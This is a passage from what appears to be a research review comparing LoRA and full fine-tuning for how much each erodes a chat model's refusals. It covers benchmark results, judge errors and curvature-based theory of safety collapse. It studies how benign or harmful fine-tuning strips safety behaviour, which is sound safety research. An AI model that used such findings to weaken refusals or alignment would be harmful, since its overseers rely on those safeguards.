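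These results could reflect the same confound, since a method that learns less may also forget less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fit the new task equally well. The models trained with LoRA still lost less of their general ability to predict text, which suggests that the advantage comes from the method itself. At high learning rates, however, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. That result comes from a sweep on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, but the same problem could affect safety experiments that use LoRA with a high learning rate.

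Even if LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, it can still forget a lot. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA improved on the new task, but its performance on the original domains dropped substantially. A penalty that held the weights closer to the original model recovered roughly 4 percentage points.

The forgetting results make it plausible that LoRA is safer at equal task performance, but none of the three papers measured refusals, so the results aren't evidence about safety itself. Developers teach refusal late and with far less data than pretraining uses, so it could be easier to lose than the ability to predict text. LoRA's advantage on general abilities could therefore shrink or vanish for safety.

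### Full fine-tuning with better settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety that researchers blame on fine-tuning itself. Kim, Kwak and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and batch sizes from 16 to 256. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each step, much like using a larger batch. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more passes over the data.

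The best settings lowered the harmful-response rate on AdvBench from 15.96% with ordinary full fine-tuning to 4.62%. When the training data was Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. It fell by more percentage points in two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.46% to 13.27% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% in Phi-3.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA, so their paper is one of the few that compare LoRA with both ordinary and tuned full fine-tuning. The first four rows of the table give harmful-response rates (lower is better), and the last two measure usefulness and truthfulness (higher is better).

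| Test | Ordinary full fine-tuning | Tuned full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
| SafetyInstruct | 8.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 5.66% | 6.37% | 5.66% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 57.50% | 48.85% | 44.40% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.58 | 37.22 | 42.78 |

LoRA appears about four times as safe as ordinary full fine-tuning on AdvBench, a gap of 12.2 points. The gap shrinks to 0.9 points when full fine-tuning is tuned, which is less than one standard error on the set's 520 prompts. Most of LoRA's apparent advantage on this test therefore came from the settings used for ordinary full fine-tuning. LoRA kept a 4.5-point lead over tuned full fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to trick models into complying. The rates there are consistent with a test of 2,000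 prompts, and if that is the test's size, the lead is nearly three standard errors.

The search for full fine-tuning settings took both safety and usefulness into account, so the tuned result probably overstates its safety somewhat. The main text describes no such search for LoRA and gives neither its rank nor its learning rate. Both of the safer models also did worse on harmless prompts than the ordinary model, so part of their safety may come from a general tendency not to comply.

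It is also unclear whether the models learned equally well from Dolly. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks that a language model scores from 1 to 10. The tuned model scored 4.89 and the ordinary one 4.46, so tuning didn't reduce usefulness by this measure. But *Safe LoRA* reports 6.31 for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning. The two papers used different versions of GPT-4 as judge, but if fine-tuning lowers the score, a model that learned nothing from Dolly would score best. Equal MT-Bench scores therefore don't show equal learning, and the LoRA model has no reported MT-Bench score in this comparison.

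The choice of data mattered even more than the settings. With ORCA, another general instruction set, the same model answered none of the harmful prompts after training on 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. Its MT-Bench scores were 4.83 and 5.04, about as good as with Alpaca.

### Learning rate and the first few steps

Fine-tuning erodes safety and teaches the task at different speeds. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the harmful-response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after ten training steps and again after the full run of more than 600.

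| Training data | Before | After 10 steps | After the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Samsum (conversation summaries) | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

About 90% of the increase on the database task, and 86% on the summaries, came within the first ten steps. The paper attributes this to the first few tokens of an answer. The training answers often open differently from how the aligned model would, so those tokens produce by far the largest gradients, and the early steps mostly change how answers begin. A refusal also depends heavily on how the answer begins, so these steps disrupt it too.

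If most of the harm is done before the model has learned much, stopping early to match a weaker model's accuracy won't undo it. A lower learning rate could help more by keeping the first steps small, and a larger batch could help by making each step less noisy. Thinking Machines points out that LoRA's effective learning rate rises during training because its matrix B starts at zero. At a learning rate copied from full fine-tuning, LoRA's first updates are therefore probably small. At ten times that rate, its early progress on the task is similar to that of full fine-tuning, so there is less reason to expect its early damage to be smaller. No experiment covered here tests this.

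Lower learning rates tend to go with safer models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorted Dolly into five parts by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each at several learning rates. Lower rates reduced the loss of safety, and at 0.00001 even the riskiest part gave a harmful-response rate of only 13.9%. But a lower rate also slows learning, so this result alone can't show that the model stayed safer without losing task performance. *Safe LoRA* hints that safety and usefulness can go together. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with LoRA, and at a suitable learning rate the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose by only about 3 points. Higher rates eroded safety more but also made the model much less useful, so a user who tuned for usefulness would have avoided them.

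Longer training does not always increase harmful responses. Kim and colleagues found that at a low learning rate, extending the training lowered the harmful-response rate from 15.56% to 8.56% with no loss on MT-Bench. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmful-response rate rose early and stayed up. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and saw the rate fall from 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca to 23.0% after five. A comparison after one pass may therefore measure a method when its harmful-response rate is highest, and that peak may come at different times for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

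### Safety measured alongside accuracy

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, uses task accuracy to choose which fine-tuned model to test. They argue that practitioners pick the settings that do best on the task, so researchers should test the safety of the resulting models.

The study used four chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) and five harmless datasets. Alpaca has no standard measure of accuracy, but the other four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (school math problems), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The study trained each model on each dataset with LoRA at rank 16 or 64, attached either to the query and value matrices or to all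 linear layers. Each run made five passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after each, for a total of 400 checkpoints.

The safety evaluation used 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 500 more from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent, and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

Accuracy rose throughout training in nearly every case. Harmful answers generally increased over the first two passes through the data and then declined. For both 8-billion-parameter models, the average harmful-response rate ended close to where it began. Qwen3-4B started out quite harmful but became safer, and only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. These averages cover all four LoRA settings, so they can't show whether rank or target modules made a difference.

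The table shows the most accurate LoRA checkpoint for each model and dataset. Each cell gives the checkpoint's harmful-response rate, then its accuracy gain in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% (+26.1) | 10.8% (+29.3) | 10.7% (+49.4) | 17.1% (+45.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% (+22.5) | 3.6% (+26.0) | 6.5% (+9.3) | 7.8% (+18.8) |
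| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% (+15.1) | 14.2% (+45.8) | 48.7% (+8.7) | 5.2% (+2.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% (+32.4) | 5.7% (+54.0) | 35.8% (+4.6) | 7.1% (+4.1) |

The harmful-response rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, but most changes were small. Llama-3.1-8B is typical. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, while its harmful-response rate rose from 5.11% to 6.93%, an increase of 1.8 points, or a little over two standard errors. SaLoRA reports a much larger rise of 23 points after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca at the same learning rate and batch size, though the model, data and prompts all differ.

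Gains in task score did not reliably predict how much safety a model lost. Qwen3-8B gained 54 points on Science10k and became slightly safer, whereas Llama-3.2-1B gained 45 points on BoolQ and became clearly less safe. Some of these gains probably came from learning the answer format. The smaller Llama model scored 19.3% on ARC before fine-tuning, worse than guessing among four options, so it may have known more than it could express in the required format.

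These results suggest that LoRA's safety can't be predicted from its accuracy, and that learning more doesn't always mean forgetting more. They don't show whether full fine-tuning would be less safe at the same accuracy, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained only with LoRA. The researchers chose the rank, target modules and number of passes by accuracy, but they didn't tune the learning rate, which matters a great deal in other experiments. They kept it at 0.0002 and set α equal to the rank, following the documentation of a popular training library. Each result comes from a single checkpoint, with no repeated runs.

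In the same paper they retested Safe LoRA, a method for repairing a LoRA update after training, and it often cost accuracy.

### When the judge is wrong

The two largest increases in the table, for the Qwen models on ARC, are mostly measurement errors. After training on questions whose correct answer is a single letter, a model may answer every prompt with a letter, even a request for help with a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. In one example, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too. A one-word reply like this gives no help with the crime, so it reflects a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

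Llama Guard may have been equally unreliable when it rated a model as safe. Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ, whose answers are just as short. Some of that drop could come from how Llama Guard handles one-word replies rather than from any improvement in the model.

To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model, in this case GPT-2. Incoherent answers have high perplexity, and the harmful-response rate rose with perplexity among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints. They recommend reporting perplexity alongside any safety result. This check matters when comparing methods because the method that learns a narrow answer format more thoroughly could look more dangerous.

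Even when answers are coherent, judges can measure different things. The judge that comes with SORRY-Bench marks whether an answer complies with the request, while Llama Guard marks whether its content is harmful. Models trained on Alpaca generally complied more often than they produced harmful content, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something safe. The two measures agreed better for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, harm could fall between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose.

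The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses much less often than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more often on the 500 prompts with clearly harmful intent.

### How the same score can give 25% or 87%

For LoRA on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found a harmful-response rate of 25.2%, while *Safe LoRA* reports 86.67%, even though the harmfulness scores were nearly the same. Much of this gap comes from different counting rules. Qi and colleagues count only answers with the top score of 5. *Safe LoRA* counts every answer that contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list, so a vague reply or a polite change of subject counts as a successful attack.

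The averages show how far apart the two rules are. A harmfulness score of 2.18 is 1.18 above the minimum of 1. The 25.2% of answers that scored 5 each contribute 4 points above the minimum, which accounts for

0.252 × 4 = 1.008

of that 1.18. The remaining 0.172 has to come from answers that scored 2, 3 or 4, and each of these adds at least 1. So at most 17.2% of the answers fell in the middle, and at least 57.6% got a 1, the score for refusing or steering the conversation elsewhere. In *Safe LoRA*, only 13.33% of answers contained a refusal phrase. If those scored 1, the rest averaged about 2.4, which is closer to general information than to serious help.

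Either many answers were refusals that contained none of the listed phrases, or the two models behaved differently. They may well have, because their training differed considerably. *Safe LoRA* used rank 8, a learning rate of 0.00005, a batch size of 5 and five passes over the data, or about 50,000 steps, compared with about 3,100 for Qi and colleagues.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders within one paper. *Safe LoRA* also reports on a Llama-2 model trained on conversation summaries with 100 harmful examples mixed in. Its harmfulness score was 2.63, worse than the Alpaca model's 2.25, but only 45.45% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase, about half the Alpaca model's rate.

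A comparison at equal task performance needs the same judge and counting rule for both methods, and should ideally check that the result holds under a different judge or rule. Phrase counting is especially risky because fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, and LoRA and full fine-tuning may change that wording by different amounts.

### Seeds and sampling temperature

Even with equal accuracy and a good judge, one run per method may not be enough. Fraser and colleagues compared seeds and also tested the same checkpoint five times, so that differences among those five results came only from sampling.

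*Sampling temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated tests of the same model gave different results, which generally varied more after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request on one try and wrote racist abuse on another. A single test could therefore make a method look safer by luck.

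Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful-response rate of every Llama model tested, but made no clear difference for Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one Llama model might have concluded that temperature had no effect or the opposite effect. The increase is another reason to be careful with papers that always use the most probable token, as Qi and colleagues did. That setting makes results repeatable, but many people use chat models at a higher temperature.

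Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, using Google's Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average toxicity of Mistral's answers. The Llama model complied more often as training went on, but its answers didn't become much more toxic, partly because some were too weak to do what the user asked. A compliance test would overstate the harm from a method that makes a model more compliant but less capable.

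When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, the harmful-response rate fell. They suspect that OpenAI applies additional safety measures during or after fine-tuning. That would be good for users, but it would also mean that results from such models provide little evidence about the training method itself.

Their models didn't show the recovery with longer training that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed. The learning rate can't easily explain this difference, because theirs was 0.00002, a tenth of the other paper's. They also used a batch size of 64, which meant fewer steps per pass through the data. Their models therefore had much less opportunity to drift, but still lost more safety.

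The choice of judge explains at least part of the difference. Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge to measure compliance. In the other paper, Llama-3.2-1B also got worse on that measure with more training on Alpaca, even as Llama Guard's count of harmful answers fell. The starting models may also differ. Fraser and colleagues describe theirs as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the models had much less safety training to lose or recover.

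## What theory says about low-rank updates and safety

None of the experiments so far fully separates the effect of LoRA's low rank from the effects of learning rate, update size and how much the model learned. A proof could do this, because it can hold the other factors fixed. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* conjectures that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many unnecessary directions and that limiting the rank reduces the interference. That paper is about protecting reasoning ability while adding refusals, but the same argument would apply to protecting refusals.

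### What a limit on rank bounds

Any update ΔW of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces, known as its singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's input, and each uᵢ is a direction of length 1 in its output. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The *singular value* σᵢ is the strength of a piece, so an input of length 1 along vᵢ changes the output by σᵢ along uᵢ. The overall size of the update, its Frobenius norm, is

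‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

Take two updates of size 1. A rank-1 update has a single piece, so σ₁ = 1. If a rank-64 update has equal singular values, then 64σ² = 1 and each is 0.125. The rank-1 update can therefore change the output eight times as much along one direction. In general, the largest singular value satisfies

‖ΔW‖/√r ≤ σ₁ ≤ ‖ΔW‖

For an update of fixed size, the upper limit on its largest singular value, σ₁, doesn't depend on the rank r. Lowering the rank only raises the smallest value σ₁ can take, because the update has fewer directions to spread over. A limit on rank therefore doesn't cap the change along any one direction.

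Limiting the rank of an update caps the number of directions it can change. A rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs leaves 4,080 independent input directions unchanged. This protects refusals only if they depend on the unchanged directions, and nothing in LoRA's design ensures that, because training changes whichever directions help with the task.

If the update's directions were random, the expected squared change along any fixed input direction would be ‖ΔW‖²/4096 at every rank. A rank-1 update would usually have little effect along that direction and occasionally a large one, while an update spread evenly over all 4096 directions would always have the same small effect.

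A low-rank update isn't necessarily small either, as Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 updates showed. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that LoRA produced larger updates than full training in most layers when adding safety training to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Limiting the distance from the aligned weights

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for fine-tuning near the aligned weights that depends on how far the weights move, not on the direction. If they move at most a distance ε, the safety gap (how much worse a model predicts its original safety answers than the best possible model would) grows by at most L · ε. The proof assumes only that the fit to the safety data changes by at most L per unit of distance in the allowed region. Smooth networks meet this condition for some L, so trained models very probably do too. But Chen and colleagues don't estimate L, and their bound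 covers only training that limits distance, which ordinary LoRA doesn't do.

Restricting the update to low rank can't make L larger, because L is a worst case over the allowed updates and the restriction only removes some of them. This slightly favors LoRA, but the theorem doesn't show whether L falls by half or hardly at all.

A companion theorem guarantees that fine-tuning reduces the task gap by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′), where g is the gradient of the task loss and L′ measures how fast that gradient changes. The proof uses one gradient step of length ‖g‖/L′, so it works only if ε is at least that large. The theorem as printed omits this condition, without which the bound would imply progress even when ε is zero and the weights can't move.

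### Limiting the loss on safety data

Chen and colleagues also analyze a second strategy, which adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the user needs a substitute. Training then minimizes

(task loss) + λ × (loss on the substitute safety data)

where λ sets the weight on safety. The bound on the safety gap has one term that shrinks as 1/λ. Its other terms grow with the mismatch between the substitute and the original data, in both prompts and answers.

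The price in task performance is at most

λ × Σ D(x) · KL(x)

summed over prompts x that occur in both the safety set and the task set. D(x) is the share of the safety set that prompt x makes up, and KL(x) measures how far the two sets' answers to it differ. If the sets have no prompts in common, the bound on the price is zero.

One of the two assumptions behind these results is that log-probabilities are bounded. The paper states only an upper limit C, which always holds because a log-probability is never above zero, but the proof needs a bound on both sides. That bound alone keeps the safety gap from exceeding C. The 1/λ term in the proof is 2C/λ, which was always more than 2C in the trade-off experiment, where λ ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The theorem correctly links more weight on safety to a smaller gap, but it guarantees nothing at those settings.

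The second assumption, realizability, is that some setting of the trainable parameters reproduces the ideal answers exactly. The proof of the task result needs a stronger version, in which a single setting gives ideal task answers to task prompts and ideal safety answers to all other prompts, because the proof compares the trained model with such a model. No real model meets this requirement exactly, and a few passes of training may not reach the optimum that the theorem describes.

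None of the paper's bounds contains the rank or the number of trained parameters. In the second strategy, these could matter only through the realizability assumption, which would be harder to meet for LoRA because a rank-16 adapter can reach fewer models than full fine-tuning can. This does not imply that LoRA is either more or less safe.

The fine-tuning stage used LoRA throughout, at rank 16 on the query and value matrices (8.4 million parameters). Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a general instruction set with answers from GPT-4, which stood in for safety data. For the second strategy, they tried different substitutes for Orca. Alpaca prompts with GPT-4's answers gave a smaller gap than the same prompts with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Orca itself gave the smallest. Fine-tuning on code lost the least task performance, which they attribute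 to its small overlap with Orca. Overlap here means similarity of subject, whereas in the theorem it means identical prompts. Limiting distance reduced learning more than adding safety data did.

These results confirm the predicted tendencies for LoRA at one rank. They can't show that LoRA changes the trade-off, because the experiments didn't include full fine-tuning or other ranks.

### Can a harmless update drift toward safety directions?

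A distance bound ignores direction, and a large update could be harmless if it avoided the directions that refusals depend on. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that an update that starts out avoiding those directions won't keep avoiding them.

Their main tool is the *Fisher information matrix*, F, which describes how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts change when its weights move. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are the sharp directions, where a small movement does a lot of damage. An appendix by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, brackets this loss from both sides:

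½λ_d ‖PΔθ‖² ≤ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ½λ₁ ‖Δθ‖²

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ_d is the d-th largest, and PΔθ is the part of the update that lies in the d sharpest directions. The upper bound depends on the size of the update and the lower bound on how much of it lies in those directions, but neither includes its rank.

Springer and colleagues first consider random updates. In a model with n weights, a random update puts about d/n of its squared length into d sensitive directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million, so harmless fine-tuning would almost never damage refusals if updates were random. In practice it often damages them, so real updates can't be random in this sense.

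Their explanation has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few sharp directions account for nearly all of F.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning step is almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning gradient turns toward the sharp directions as training proceeds, at a rate of at least γ.

A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how the drift works. Suppose the task loss is −x − cxy and refusals depend only on y. Both weights start at zero, where changing y alone doesn't affect the task loss, so the first step changes only x. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the task loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², it grows as λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This is the paper's "quartic" law, in which early safety loss grows with the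 fourth power of training time.

The printed proof doesn't establish the quartic law for a real model, though the law may still hold there, as it does exactly in the toy model. The approximation ½ΔθᵀFΔθ has an error of up to the cube of the distance moved, times a constant. That distance is proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. With every constant set to 1, the guaranteed loss is t⁴/8 and the possible error is t³, so the proof guarantees a positive loss only when t exceeds 8.

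The sharp directions can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues say this affects their result only through constant factors and lower-order corrections. But their appendix subtracts a term ρt² from a drift of γt²/2, and both terms grow as t². Some drift therefore remains only if γ > 2ρ, although the paper gives the condition as γ > ρ.

### Do trained models meet the three conditions?

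There is some support for low-rank sensitivity. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found a few dominant eigenvalues, but part of this pattern is automatic because a matrix estimated from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the model. Guo and colleagues provide a better check because they estimated F for both 100 refusals and 100 answers to science questions. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers, though some of this difference could arise because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do. Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety training made these directions about a hundred times less sharp, so aligned models may meet the low-rank part of the condition better than the sharpness part.

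Initial orthogonality is doubtful for ordinary instruction data, and Springer and colleagues don't measure the overlap at the first step. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that most of the rise in harmful answers came within ten steps, which looks more like direct overlap from the start than slow drift. Springer and colleagues' framework allows for direct overlap, in which case safety loss grows with t², but that case doesn't need the curvature argument.

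None of these papers measures curvature coupling, the condition that makes drift unavoidable. Springer and colleagues say the second-order terms take too much compute to calculate. An approximation seems possible, though, because subtracting the gradient before one tiny step from the gradient after it shows the direction in which the gradient is changing.

The proofs also assume that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to every safety prompt, which no trained model does. An appendix weakens this assumption, but even the weaker version implies that a small update can't improve safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found lower harmful-response rates after fine-tuning in five of their 16 most accurate checkpoints. Fine-tuning may have changed those models too much for a theory of small updates to apply.

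The paper shows that updates starting at right angles to safety directions won't necessarily stay that way, but it doesn't show that drift is inevitable in real models. It still raises a fair objection to methods that project updates away from safety directions once, before training, and never recompute those directions.

### LoRA follows a different path

Springer and colleagues' theorems describe training in which every weight follows its own gradient, which isn't how weights change under LoRA. LoRA adds a product BA to the original weight matrix, where A starts random and B starts at zero. The first step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the combined matrix in proportion to gAᵀA instead of its gradient g.

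Multiplying the gradient by AᵀA can undo the initial orthogonality. Suppose a matrix has one row and two inputs, with gradient g = (1, 1) and sensitive direction s = (1, −1). These are orthogonal, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so full fine-tuning starts with no movement along s. If A = (1, 0), multiplying by AᵀA keeps the first entry of g and deletes the second, so LoRA's first step is proportional to (1, 0), which has a component along s. This component averages to zero over random choices of A, but it usually isn't zero in any single run. With 4096 inputs instead of two, it would typically be about 1/64 of the step's length.

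Springer and colleagues tested an *overlap score*, which puts the finished update into the Fisher formula. For full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little, but for LoRA it didn't clearly track harm. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning can't account for.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* calls these *intruder dimensions*. They are strong singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that are nearly at right angles to all of the original ones. LoRA often produces them and full fine-tuning doesn't. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive when they appear. Their formula gives a critical strength for each layer:

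s* = θ / ((α/r) · σ₁(BA))

The threshold θ depends only on the singular values of the original matrix, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter. If s* is below 1, the adapter as trained has already crossed the threshold. With θ = 0.5, the rank-1 update of size 1 crosses it, but the evenly spread rank-64 update of the same size doesn't. Xie and Alanwar report that full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that the update stays far below the threshold in every layer.

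Across 18 adapters, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. Giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold does about as well, so this result alone is weak evidence for the formula. Stronger evidence comes from comparisons at equal update size, in which layers predicted to be above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. The formula assumes that an adapter's directions are random relative to the original matrix. Trained adapters only approximately meet this assumption, and their intruder dimensions appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

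This is the reverse of the conjecture about interference, because here the damage comes from concentrating an update in a few directions. But Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting as worse prediction of Wikipedia text, not as lost refusals. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning after one task, and forgets more only after several tasks in a row.

Another theorem does favor restricted updates. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) proves that, at equal update size, the bound on forgetting is tighter for a fixed-rank method than for full fine-tuning. The bound uses the largest curvature, λ₁, for full fine-tuning and the (r+1)th largest, λᵣ₊₁, for the fixed-rank method. The advantage comes from keeping the update out of the r sharpest directions, which ordinary LoRA doesn't require.

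*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound on forgetting that depends on the angle between the directions that different tasks use. The bound doesn't depend on rank as long as LoRA's gradients are concentrated in about one direction, which the paper observes but doesn't prove. On real benchmarks, forgetting still varied by 10 to 19% across ranks.

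### Theory against direct comparisons

Guo et al. and Springer et al. also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo et al. fine-tuned two chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes, using rank 32 for LoRA. GPT-4o mini judged the answers to the HEx-PHI prompts. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Examples | Harmful: before | Harmful: full | Harmful: LoRA | MMLU: before | MMLU: full | MMLU: LoRA |
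|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 | 6.2% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 | 7.3% | 57.9% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 71.7% |

LoRA was safer in every row, by 26 to 73 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank limit, which they say restricts movement along safety-sensitive directions. But a limit on rank doesn't do that by itself, and their own results suggest that LoRA was safer because its updates were smaller. The Llama model's harmful-response rate after LoRA rose from 2.4% to 44.8% with 50 times as much data, while the rank stayed at 32. They accept that accumulated drift eventually overwhelms LoRA's protection.

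The full fine-tuning runs also severely damaged general ability, cutting Llama's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. With 100 examples, LoRA trained for only about 20 steps, starting from B = 0, and its scores suggest that the model barely changed. The learning rates differed (0.00005 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA), and Guo and colleagues didn't measure how well either method learned from Alpaca.

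Springer and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, but ran LoRA at rank 64 for three passes over the data and full fine-tuning for one. They trained separately on conversation summaries, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 school math problems, and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 1.11 and scored 1.10 to 1.31 after LoRA and 1.38 to 1.77 after full fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B started at 1.24 and became much more harmful with both methods. LoRA was slightly safer than full fine-tuning on summaries (2.07 against 2.15) and Alpaca (2.68 against 2.92) but worse on math (3.63 against 3.42).

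LoRA's advantage on Llama was less consistent on data chosen to cause harm. After training on 100 Alpaca examples picked for their effect on safety, the Llama model had a harmfulness score of 1.18 with LoRA and 3.70 with full fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, the scores were 2.46 and 3.65. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on risky financial advice (4.71 versus 3.82) and on openly harmful examples (4.89 versus 4.51). With the same rank-64 limit, the harmfulness score barely changed after training on math problems but came close to the maximum after training on other data.

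## Measurements of weights, activations and loss inside fine-tuned models

How an update affects refusals depends on which parts of the model produce them and which directions the update changes. The theory makes assumptions about both. Researchers have tried to determine them empirically by comparing a model's weights before and after training, comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measuring its loss on harmful text.

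### Evidence that safety depends on a small part of the model

Much of this research began with the finding that refusals seem to depend on a small part of the model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work. In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues located sparse regions of weights that a model's safety depends on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal, and adding it makes a model refuse even harmless prompts. Li and Kim's safety-only units were also a small part of the model, making up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

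Identifying a model's safety-related parameters has not been enough to preserve its safety during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the sparse regions they had identified did not keep the model safe, and another group found the same for a different set of safety-related parameters. Li and Kim got partial protection from freezing units, but they also froze some that served general usefulness.

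### Training refusals with one direction per matrix

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* measures how many directions a model needs in order to learn to refuse. The researchers used three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had been trained to work through hard problems step by step and complied with many harmful requests. They trained these models on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

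To describe the shape of an update, they used its *stable rank*, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²

An update's stable rank is 50 if it has 50 equally strong directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates, however many weak directions there are. After full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. In these layers, the strongest direction in a matrix therefore accounted for about 1 to 2.5% of the update's squared size.

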